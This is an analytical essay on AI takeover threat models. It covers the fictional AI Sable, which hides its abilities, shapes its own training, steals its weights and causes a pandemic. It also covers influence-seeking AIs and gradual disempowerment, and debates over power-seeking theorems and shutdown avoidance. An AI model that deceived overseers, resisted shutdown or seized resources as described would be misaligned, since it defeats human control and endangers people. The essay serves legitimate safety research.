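Habryka accepts that people must stop AIs from seizing data centres. In his 2022 exchange with Shlegeris, he expected most possible futures to end in disaster at that stage or an earlier one. But he also expected disaster in most of the futures that got past it.

Habryka argued that AI would keep improving. Even if a company secured its data centre against a moderately capable AI, someone would later build one much more intelligent than people, which could kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon, nuclear weapons or a new technology. To be safe, people would have to stop AI development at some point, which he thought would be hard without the help of an AI that could itself kill nearly everyone. He therefore called securing the data centre the easy problem and objected to treating it as the typical case.

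Shlegeris answered that people could check a few enormously powerful actions very carefully. Such checks would work only if people had learned to judge plans they could not have devised themselves, and neither Shlegeris nor Habryka claimed that anyone could do this yet.

### What the AI gains first in detailed scenarios

SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recounts the story that Yudkowsky and Soares tell in the middle part of their book, about an AI called Sable. The company Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 specialised chips for 16 hours to solve mathematical problems. During the night, Sable works out that it could achieve more without the company's restrictions, and it influences its own further training so that later copies will share its plan. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was unsolved when the book came out, but holds back to avoid attracting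 attention.

After Galvanic releases Sable to business customers, the copies begin to coordinate. They steal the files needed to run Sable elsewhere, and they obtain 2,000 chips through some mix of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverting computing capacity. For the next two months, they collect money from scams and honest remote work, recruit human helpers and seek access to laboratories. Three months later, Sable sees competition from other AI companies as the main threat, and it sabotages them.

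Sable can't reach some military laboratories and fears that a competing AI will emerge, so it causes a pandemic that kills 10% of the world's population within six months. It doesn't try to kill everyone, because it still needs people to maintain the machines it runs on. The survivors devote every available chip to running a version of Sable that designs treatments, and they let AIs and robots do the jobs of those who died. Sable becomes superintelligent only about three years after the story begins. Humanity then dies out, either because Sable kills the remaining people or as a side effect of its industry.

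In this story, accumulation leads up to the final act rather than replacing it. But the early chapters could almost illustrate the gradual view. People lose control long before the end, and even the pandemic serves mainly to bring Sable more computing power and a larger role in the economy.

Yudkowsky and Soares would give this little weight, because they don't offer the plot as a forecast. In *Resources for Part II*, they say that many paths lead to the same destination. They compare the situation to a game against Stockfish, a chess program that will beat any human even though nobody can predict its moves. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think that even an AI with the abilities of a moderately gifted human genius would win, because it could copy itself almost instantly, think faster and work without breaks. If they are right, blocking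 one path, such as theft, would achieve little.

The comparison with chess assumes that the AI starts with a full set of pieces. A very strong chess program can still lose if it starts without its queen, and in its first weeks Sable has only 2,000 stolen chips and depends on nobody noticing. A review in Lawfare lists questions that the book leaves unsettled, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI and whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed.

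The blogger Scott Alexander makes a related criticism in *Book Review* (2025). Sable becomes much more intelligent when it runs on more chips, so it goes from safe to dangerous overnight. Alexander calls this an extra assumption, which replaces many competing AIs that improve over years with a single AI that changes suddenly. He writes that if the authors think such a leap is likely, it is their central disagreement with more moderate researchers and they should spend more time defending it.

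Alexander contrasts Sable with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario he worked on. In that scenario, an AI gradually becomes misaligned while its developers test it, and the company releases it for ordinary commercial reasons. People then hand it control of the economy step by step because that makes economic sense. The AI accumulates enormous power but needs far less hacking than Sable. *How misaligned AI personas lead to human extinction*, the script of an educational video, also starts from a world where people have already given human-level AIs a wide range of tasks.

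80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) introduces a video that retells Sable's story without some of the book's assumptions about technology. In the video, Sable runs as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind, and it reasons in words as current AIs do. The film-makers explain in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a risky scenario. The plot still works without the sudden leap, but the retelling isn't evidence of how likely that plot is.

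The gradual and sudden accounts can also both be true of the same AI. Sotala notes in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) that an AI might slowly acquire a great deal of power and then find a way to suddenly become far more powerful.

### What each side means by "catastrophic"

Part of the disagreement is about what "catastrophic" means. In Shlegeris's technical sense, an action can be catastrophic even if it hurts nobody at the time. Habryka means something closer to the death of nearly everyone. Suppose an AI secretly takes over its data centre in January and kills most people two years later. Even if the two agreed about every event in between, Shlegeris would call the takeover the catastrophic action, while Habryka would say it was the killing.

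Sotala's definition falls between these. He uses "major strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, even if it would not let an AI rule the world. An AI that struck too soon and failed to take over might still kill hundreds of millions of people. It would need much less power for that than for a decisive strategic advantage, so an AI that misjudged its chances could commit a single devastating act earlier than Bostrom's account suggests.

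Clearer definitions would not end the dispute. Shlegeris suggested that a better title for the post might have been that catastrophic actions by AIs are mostly not "pivotal acts", meaning single acts that settle the world's future. Habryka thought that title would be even more mistaken than the original. They still disagreed about how much danger would remain if people prevented every early seizure.

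## The view that power would be handed over or earned

Even if people prevented AI systems from seizing power early on, the systems could still gain it because people gave it to them. Suppose a company lets an AI agent check its invoices. The agent does this well, so the company lets it pay them, then choose suppliers, then manage the whole purchasing budget. After a few years, the agent controls a great deal of money, and nobody on the staff knows the suppliers well enough to take over. If most companies, banks and ministries did the same, AI systems could end up with much of the world's power without hacking anything.

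Writers who expect AI systems to earn power or be handed it disagree about whether the systems would have to want it. Some think AIs with hidden goals would make themselves useful to gain influence. Others think people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what its users asked.

### Influence through useful work

Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like* contains a story of each kind. The one without power-seeking AI begins with the difference between goals that are easy and hard to measure. A political campaign can test thousands of messages to find out which win votes, but no such test can show whether voting for that candidate would help create the kind of society the voter wants. AI makes trial and error much more powerful, so institutions keep getting better at reaching the goals they can measure.

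In this story, companies pursue profit until they make it mostly by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Investors still own shares, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have influence. People correct such problems until the corrections become too complicated for them, and then they have to leave those to AI as well. Many people do get richer during this period, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. The crimes result from the goal that people gave the companies' systems, and no AI has to want power for itself.

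In the other story, AIs do seek influence. Training searches through a huge number of possible systems and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence would score well, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default.

At first, such systems gain influence mostly by being useful and looking harmless. They provide services that make money for themselves and their owners, or give sensible policy advice so that people consult them more. Rewarding the systems that seem trustworthy doesn't solve the problem, because seeming trustworthy then becomes the best way to gain influence. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack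 sets off a series of failures, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because their priority is now what they will control afterwards.

In this scenario, AIs accumulate influence lawfully and then suddenly turn on society. Their motive is the weak point, because the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose if society collapsed. They would need to expect even more influence after the collapse, or to fear that people were about to take back the influence they had given them.

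Taking back power that had been handed to AIs might be difficult. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AIs, would oppose a return to the old arrangement. The company with the purchasing agent could change its mind fairly easily in the first year, but a whole economy might not be able to.

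### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control without any coordinated power-seeking by AI. They start from why economies and governments serve people at all. One reason is that people influence these institutions deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Another is that the institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more, though we tend to overlook it because we have never lived without it.

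In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did nearly all work better and more cheaply, much less money would reach people through wages, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

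Competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI. A company that has people check every decision will be slower than one that lets AI decide, and it may go out of business. The belief that jobs will be automated also pushes companies toward AI. If students think AI will soon do a job, they have less reason to train for it, and employers then have fewer qualified people to hire.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. If an economy grows tenfold while the share paid to workers falls from 60% to 12%, workers as a group earn twice as much as before. But they have far less influence over what the economy produces, which is relative disempowerment. If their share falls to 3% instead, they earn half as much as before, even though the economy appears to be thriving. If AI companies have also driven up the price of land and energy, some people may be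 unable to afford necessities, which is absolute disempowerment. Income from investments or government payments could soften either outcome.

Governments might change in a similar way. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes, and their citizens tend to have less say in government. The same could happen in a state that lived on taxes from AI companies. Rulers also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, and automated forces would remove that limit. Even sharing out the profits from AI among people who had lost their jobs, a sensible remedy, could make them more dependent, because the state would gain power over them just as it stopped needing their work.

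This process does not require a misaligned AI, because society as a whole could move further from what people want even if every AI faithfully did what its users asked. But a misaligned AI would benefit from such a world, because people could routinely give it the control over budgets, factories and weapons that it would otherwise have to steal.

### Many smaller harms

A catastrophe can build gradually without anyone gaining power. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive risk with accumulative risk. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. With an accumulative risk, a series of less severe disruptions weakens society until a further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor. Kasirzadeh describes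 damage accumulating, whereas Shlegeris describes an AI accumulating power.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop more dangerous diseases. Surveillance has spread and trust has fallen. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised new ones have appeared. A healthy society might cope with any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to deal with.

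People cause much of this harm by misusing AI or adopting it carelessly, so the scenario doesn't require an AI that seeks power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional result of many AI systems rather than the act of one.

Adam Bales, a co-author of the review that used the boat-racing example, explicitly leaves power-hungry AI out of a related argument. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will interact to become much worse than the sum of their separate effects, and that the total could amount to an existential catastrophe. For example, a cyberattack that closes hospitals might kill some people, and false medical advice might kill others. If both happen in the same week, people who can't reach a doctor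 may follow the false advice, and many more could die.

Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to respond, and that no AI has the kind of insatiable goal that would lead it to conquer the world to make paperclips. These assumptions make the argument useful to people who doubt that AIs would seek power. But Bales concentrates on how things could go wrong, largely setting aside benefits such as better cyber defence, and aims only to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate. We therefore can't tell from the argument how likely the catastrophe is.

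### Would people let this happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks that accounts of gradual decline leave out how people would react. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he complains that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe many processes that make the danger worse but none that would slow it down. In their scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

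Jedlička points out that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank may fail even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs may strike, form political movements or demand new laws before it does. Jedlička calls this kind of sudden social break a "social singularity", and thinks that some of the most serious disruption may come from people's expectations of advanced AI as well as from the AI itself. Jedlička also cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

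The complaint is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice the problem and stop it. They answer that companies enriched by AI would spend money to influence politics and public opinion, and that countries that held back would fall behind those that didn't. This explains how resistance could fail, but not why it would fail everywhere. People have a strong interest in keeping their incomes and votes, and for many years they could still use both to resist.

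If people refused to give AI systems more money and authority, an AI that wanted power would have slower lawful ways of getting it, and theft or force might look better.

### Why an AI might trade instead of stealing

An AI that wanted power might still choose to earn it rather than steal it. Theft gives victims a reason to retaliate, possibly with help from the police, other companies and other AIs. It also weakens rules that the thief needs. An AI with savings, rented computers and a share in a business can keep them only as long as others respect property and contracts. If it shows that the strong may take what they like, it has little protection against a stronger AI.

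Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AIs with goals unlike ours would often do better to compromise and trade than to fight, because conflict harms both sides. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein develop the idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, to reduce the danger that people or AIs would strike first out of fear. Neither side could easily trust the other to keep a single large bargain, but a long series of small trades would give both something to lose from a fight.

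In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson uses a series of simple mathematical games to examine the choice between trade and theft. Thompson imagines a superintelligence that wants zinc to make paperclips and cares nothing for the people who own it. Suppose the AI gains 6 by buying the zinc and 10 by stealing it, but loses 5 if it steals and is punished. People lose 8 if they let the theft stand. If they would lose only 3 by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI, they will do so, and an AI that expects this will buy. If they would lose 20 by punishing it, they will accept the theft, and the AI will steal.

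Thompson then makes people's position weaker. In the later games they can't punish the AI at all, but they may have other ways to influence what it does:

| People's position | What the AI does | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Buys the zinc | Punishing must cost people less than accepting the theft |
| They can't punish, but can move production to a rival AI's territory | Takes a limited share | The AI must care enough about later income |
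| They can neither punish nor leave | Taxes them | The AI must care enough about later income |
| The AI has one chance to take from them, but they can refuse to produce a surplus | Pays in advance | The AI must be willing to wait for delivery |

A patient AI has a reason not to take everything, because people who have been robbed have less reason to produce. Suppose taking everything would bring the AI 100 this year but only 10 in each later year, while a tax would bring it 40 every year. The AI does better with the tax if it values each year's income more than two-thirds as much as the previous year's. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be patient. In this account, the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI cares only about the short term.

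The results support peaceful trade less than they might seem to, because in the two middle cases the AI never buys anything. It takes a regular share of what people produce, as a gangster collects protection money. Thompson calls the AI that taxes people a "rational autocrat". People survive but lose control, so the model gives more reason to doubt that an AI would exterminate people than to doubt that it would take over.

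### When trade would stop being attractive

Trade protects people only while they have something to offer. Thompson notes that even an AI better than people at everything might leave zinc production to them and spend its own time on harder problems. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it explains why a surgeon who types faster than anyone in the hospital may still employ a typist. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that a person's work will pay for their food. Suppose a field can support either a farmer whose work is worth $20 a day to an AI, or solar panels that power $200 worth of computing. The AI would gain more by using the field for solar panels. Kulveit and colleagues discuss this kind of competition for land, energy and raw materials. The AI in Thompson's games doesn't face this choice, because it can't take the mines and replace the miners.

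The games also assume that people know who robbed them. In the zinc example, an AI would do better on average by stealing if its chance of getting caught was below about 27%. Shlegeris's AI, which takes over the monitoring first, could bring that chance close to zero, so the prospect of punishment would give it little reason to trade instead.

A more practical problem is that today's AI systems have no legal right to what they earn. Qu, Zhao and colleagues note in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) that an AI agent has great difficulty using ordinary banks because it has no identity as a person. It may control a digital wallet, but if someone takes the money, it can't go to court. Even an AI that preferred honest work might conclude that its earnings would never be safe, which is one reason Salib and Goldstein want to give AIs legal rights. *The Agent Economy* (2026) goes further, proposing that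 agents have identities independent of any human operator, own assets and make binding agreements.

Such rights would make theft less attractive, but they would also make it harder for people to take power back. An AI can work without rest and reinvest almost everything it earns. If the law protected its property as firmly as anyone else's, it could buy influence that it would otherwise have to steal or get from its developers. Refusing AIs these rights wouldn't fully prevent this, because an AI can work through a human owner who shares in the profits and so has good reason to defend the arrangement.

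### Agents that earn their own money

A few people have already tried to build AI agents that pay for themselves. Qu and colleagues call an AI a "self-sovereign agent" if it can earn and spend enough to keep itself running without ongoing human help. They think people might release one for profit or as an experiment, and that it could keep running after its creator lost interest. To support itself, the agent's expected earnings must at least cover what it spends on computing, tools and failed attempts.

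AI agents have earned little money so far. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. In April 2026, they found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long. In a 2025 test of realistic freelance projects, an agent called Manus succeeded only 2.5% of the time. Agents have improved quickly since then, so that figure is a poor guide to what they could earn now.

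One of the best-known experiments is Conway, open-source software by the developer Sigil Wen. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), it lets an agent manage its own money without a person approving each payment, and the agent's goal is to earn enough to cover its own costs. In Tiphis's post *Surviving as an AI Agent*, an agent called Fortune Cat reports that it had run on Conway for more than 230 hours and was paying for its computing in digital currency. But a person could have put that money in its wallet, so the payments don't show that it was earning enough to cover its costs.

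Another agent has published less flattering accounts. According to samiopenlife's *79 days, $2,370 spent, $50 earned*, the agent cost about $30 a day to run and made about 63 cents a day, so it would have had to earn 47 times as much to break even. Among other things, it wrote essays and posted on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents. In a later post, *The paper got rejected. Here is what it cost*, the agent acknowledged that someone else was paying for it.

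These agents show that people will deliberately give an AI money and encourage it to look after itself, so an AI doesn't have to escape or steal to get started. They don't show that an AI can yet support itself for long through honest work, let alone become powerful that way. Qu and colleagues also point out that even with plenty of money, an agent that depends on one computer stops if somebody shuts that computer down.

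An agent inside a large company doesn't need a wallet or a legal identity, because the company pays for its computers and gives it access to budgets, customers and other systems. As long as the agent makes more money than it costs, the company has a reason to keep it running and give it more to do.

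## The view that useful power need not be sought

Some philosophers think that people who warn about power-seeking AI are too quick to assume that an AI would seek power just because power would be useful to it. Most people would find a million dollars useful, but few arrange their lives around getting it. Similarly, a company might give an AI agent a large budget and wide access, and the agent might not want more of either.

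Thorstad makes a detailed case that the leading arguments give us too little reason to expect AIs to seek enough power to disempower humanity, but doesn't try to prove that AIs would avoid seeking power.

### Three claims about power

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
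- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power, and this would be an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom's wording treats Goal Pursuit as a consequence of Goal Realization. Thorstad replies that money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but that Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Goal Realization concerns one goal at a time, but Goal Pursuit is a claim about agents, who usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one.

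Gallow reaches a similar conclusion without relying on ethics. Being a billionaire would help Gallow in many ways, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. Gallow argues that anyone who assumes such drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence is already assuming something about its desires, because a drawback is something an agent doesn't want.

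These are different reasons for restraint, and they would hold back different AIs. An AI that refrains from theft only because it would probably fail may start stealing once it becomes more capable, whereas an AI that cares about the people it would rob has a reason not to steal that doesn't weaken as its abilities grow.

Even Goal Realization needs clarifying. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Buying a lottery ticket, for example, slightly raises a person's chance of becoming rich, but few people would call it a way of pursuing wealth.

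The largest gap is between Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Most people want their employers to pay them, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find ruling the world unappealing. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that a state may seek power without trying to destroy every competitor, since it may care at least a little about people elsewhere.

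The comparison with states is less reassuring about gradual accumulation of power than about extinction, because states that would never exterminate their neighbours have spied on them, stolen from them and annexed their land. The comparison with people is also flawed, because if one person in a million would seize control of the world given the chance, about 8,000 such people are alive today, and the rest of us are safe mainly because we can stop them. AI systems may also be less varied than people, since a company can run a million copies of the same model, and if that model lacks scruples, every copy will too.

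### Would misaligned agents go that far?

A common informal argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit rests on two premises, that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents and that misaligned agents would probably pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but thinks the second premise needs a much more extreme kind. The agents might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, which Thorstad calls catastrophic underweighting. Or they might value something else so highly that a realistic amount of it would outweigh that harm, which Thorstad calls rapid swamping. For example, an AI might count the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of a million points and each theorem it proves as a gain of one. If taking over the world's computers would let it prove ten million theorems, the gain would outweigh the loss.

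Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong and that an advanced AI might hide its real goals, but argues that no known example comes close to the required degree of misalignment, and that many examples involve very simple systems. In one, developers rewarded a simple agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

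Thorstad also tests a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do the same if it had this goal. It said it would not, because its aim would be to save lives and prevent suffering. Thorstad takes this as a sign that language models understand what people mean well enough to avoid such disastrous literal readings.

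The chatbot's answer is good evidence against one old fear, that an AI would do terrible things because it misunderstood an instruction, but much weaker evidence about what an AI would do when it had something to gain. A fraudster can explain very well why fraud is wrong, and the OpenAI agents that cooperated to cheat on their tests could presumably have done the same for cheating. The serious worry is about an AI that understands what people want and does something else. Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that training will produce such behavior to a catastrophic degree, but a conversation with a chatbot can't rule it out.

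### A mathematical argument for seeking power

Some researchers have tried to support instrumental convergence with mathematical proofs. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

Their model is like a one-player board game with a finite number of states. In each state the agent gets a reward, which is a number, and chooses an action that takes it to another state or leaves it where it is. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every state. The agent may care less about later rewards, so each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount rate, γ. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. At that rate, a reward of 1 at every step forever, starting now, is worth 10.

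Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward the agent would get from s onwards under the best possible policy. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

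Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state can never leave, so it gets the same reward at every step, 0.5 on average. With γ at 0.9, the discounted total is 5. Subtracting the present reward of 0.5 leaves 4.5, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives a power of 0.5. If the agent can instead move to either of two states and stay there, it will pick the better one, and its power is 2/3. With three such states, its power is 3/4.

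Turner and colleagues work out what most agents would do by taking any set of rewards and considering every way of rearranging them among the states. Suppose there are four end states, and the agent stays forever in whichever it reaches. One is shutdown, and the other three are a library, a workshop and a garden that lie behind a door. The agent maximizes only its average reward in the long run, so it doesn't matter how long it takes to reach an end state.

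There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four end states. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, because the other three rewards can be arranged in six ways. In the remaining 18, the best state is behind the door. So an agent that maximizes its reward will go through the door in three-quarters of the arrangements, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive or to have more choice.

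The general theorem applies when the lasting outcomes one action can lead to include a relabelled copy of those another action can lead to. At least as many arrangements of rewards then favour the action with more options as favour the other. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthens this result. For any arrangement in which shutdown is best, swapping its reward with that of the library, the workshop or the garden produces three different arrangements in which the door is best. The door must therefore be best in at least three times as many arrangements as shutdown. In the example, the door is best in 18 arrangements and shutdown in 6.

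Turner and Tadepalli also showed that the agent needn't choose perfectly. The result holds for many ways of making decisions, as long as they are "retargetable". This roughly means that changing the agent's settings, such as the value it puts on each outcome, can redirect its choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. The result would not apply to an agent that always chose shutdown, whatever its settings.

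More power is not always the better choice, even in this model. In another example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can go to a place that gives access to three end states or to one that gives access to only two of them. The first place has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but going there is best in only a third of cases. In the rest, the agent's favourite is one of the two end states it can reach without this detour. Turner and colleagues also caution that real agents rarely choose perfectly or see everything that matters, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

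### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

The agent at the door avoids shutdown, but it doesn't disempower anyone. Thorstad calls this problem premise shifting. Shutdown avoidance belongs to a later stage of the argument, where it explains why people couldn't simply turn off an AI that was already trying to take over, but not why an AI would try. To explain that, Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care enough about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower other agents.

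Thorstad considers two ways to support the conjecture. The first is that an agent might seize everything it could to keep its options open. But disempowering people could also close off options, because it might leave fewer agents to interact with, and an agent can like having options without being willing to do anything to get them. The second is that agents in the model are dangerous because they tend to gain power by keeping their options open. But power in the model means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an AI that wanted to save the whales might seek that too.

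Thorstad is right about what the theorem covers, but his objection weakens the forecast of a gradual takeover less, because that forecast can start from an AI that resists shutdown without wishing to rule. An AI that runs on its developers' computers survives only while they allow it to. To avoid shutdown, it has to persuade or deceive them, take control of the machines, or escape, and most of these would themselves be serious losses of control. Thorstad grants that shutdown avoidance would support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit if agents thought they had to disempower all of humanity to survive, but an AI in Shlegeris's data centre would at first need to mislead only a few administrators.

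### Dreamland

Thorstad next argues that the danger in the theorem may not be durable, meaning that people might easily remove it. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave.

The same counting argument now leads to the opposite conclusion, that most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there. If Dreamland has nine states and there are still three behind the door, the best of the twelve is in Dreamland in three-quarters of the arrangements. If Dreamland has 297 states, the figure is 99%.

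Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then telling AIs about Dreamland would be an easy remedy for the danger. Or they could reply that an intelligent agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and treat them like a single shutdown state. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it abandons the method of counting states, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

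The second reply is surely right. An AI that wants to prove theorems gains nothing from counting sheep, however many flocks there are, so Dreamland would not make it safe. But the example shows that the numbers depend on how the modeller divides up the world. If we split the garden into ten flower beds, the door is the best choice in 12 out of 13 cases instead of three out of four, although nothing about the agent has changed. So the three-quarters figure is not an estimate of how many real AIs would avoid shutdown.

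This leaves Omohundro's simpler argument that an agent with something to achieve in the outside world can't do it while switched off. It involves no counting, but it depends on a claim about which goals AIs will have.

### An agent acts on the values it has

Thorstad's remaining objection is that rearranged values are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on its own values, so we learn little about what it will do from the fact that it would behave differently under most rearrangements of them. The theorem matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those other sets of values.

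Thorstad gives the example of a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. Suppose a decent person values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500 respectively. There are 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four outcomes, and a crime has the highest value in 18 of them. This doesn't mean that the person was lucky not to be a criminal, or that three-quarters of similar people are criminals, because upbringing and moral learning make some sets of values far more likely than others. Adding more possible crimes to the list doesn't make the person more likely to commit one.

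This objection is the most damaging of Thorstad's three, because it means the count can't support predictions about real AIs. Turner and colleagues partly concede it. They write that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some arrangements may be more likely than others. An agent trained with a reward also doesn't necessarily end up with that reward as its goal, as Turner and Tadepalli point out, so counting reward functions isn't a way of counting goals.

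Defenders of the theorem can partly answer that real AIs are retargetable to some degree, because companies want general systems that they can direct to many different tasks. But redirecting an AI from bookkeeping to chemistry is different from redirecting it from helping people to robbing them. If training makes an AI refuse to steal whatever its task, changing the task won't make it steal. Its choice can still be retargeted if an unusual instruction or a tempting opportunity is enough to remove the refusal. The theorem doesn't settle how firmly training fixes such limits, but researchers can test it.

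Thorstad's conclusion also depends on how well the AI's training went. Thorstad thinks a superintelligence would need far less than perfect moral learning to see that being shut down is better than disempowering humanity. That may well be true of an AI whose training went moderately well, but the forecast of a takeover is about an AI whose training went badly, and we can't assume that it learned this.

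### What follows if desires are random

Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia and, like Tarsney, treats its unknown desires as a random draw from all possible ones. Gallow does not ask which desires training would produce. If power is a convergent goal, Sia should tend to seek it even when its desires are drawn at random.

In any one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer one option to another as the reverse, whatever the two options are. If there are several options, some may be more likely than others to be Sia's first choice, but none can be very unlikely when the list is short. With three options, each has at least a one-in-four chance of being chosen, and with four, at least one in eight.

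Gallow does find three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. In many decisions, it is also more likely to keep its present desires. Suppose it can keep them and then choose between prizes A and B, or change them in a way that will make it choose A. Two of the three possible futures involve keeping its desires, so if each is equally likely to be its favourite, it will keep them two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the wider claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

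The remaining bias is towards actions that lead to more choices later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, it will probably wait, since there is only a one-in-five chance that it likes today's prize best. The door case works the same way, so Gallow and Turner's group agree more than their titles suggest. Gallow's even odds apply to single decisions, and the door's advantage comes from the choice that follows it.

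But a bias towards further choices can lead an AI to risk its survival. In Gallow's example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many involve playing at least once, so a Sia that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it is, all else being equal, much more likely to play. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis has some truth in it but is "mostly false".

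This result undermines one argument for expecting AIs to seize power, but it isn't evidence that they would hold back. A Sia with random desires has no particular reason to respect property or care about people, and a 50% chance that it would prefer to steal would be alarming. Bales and colleagues argue that the goals future AIs will actually have are what matter, and that developers' intentions, training data and technical limits will all shape those goals. Random desires are therefore as doubtful a starting point for Gallow's criticism as for the thesis it criticises.

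### How much of the thesis Tarsney defends

Tarsney responds to Gallow and to Thorstad, who published an earlier version of the case as *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney agrees that the existing theorems assume too much about an agent's goals and circumstances, and tries to keep what is right in them.

Tarsney's definition of power includes the ability to make outcomes more or less likely. Suppose an agent with random goals can choose between two situations, and the second offers everything the first does and more. The agent is more likely to choose the second. If the second would improve the agent's prospects whatever its goals, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept at least some small risk to reach it. This somewhat supports the idea that survival, information and resources are convergent goals.

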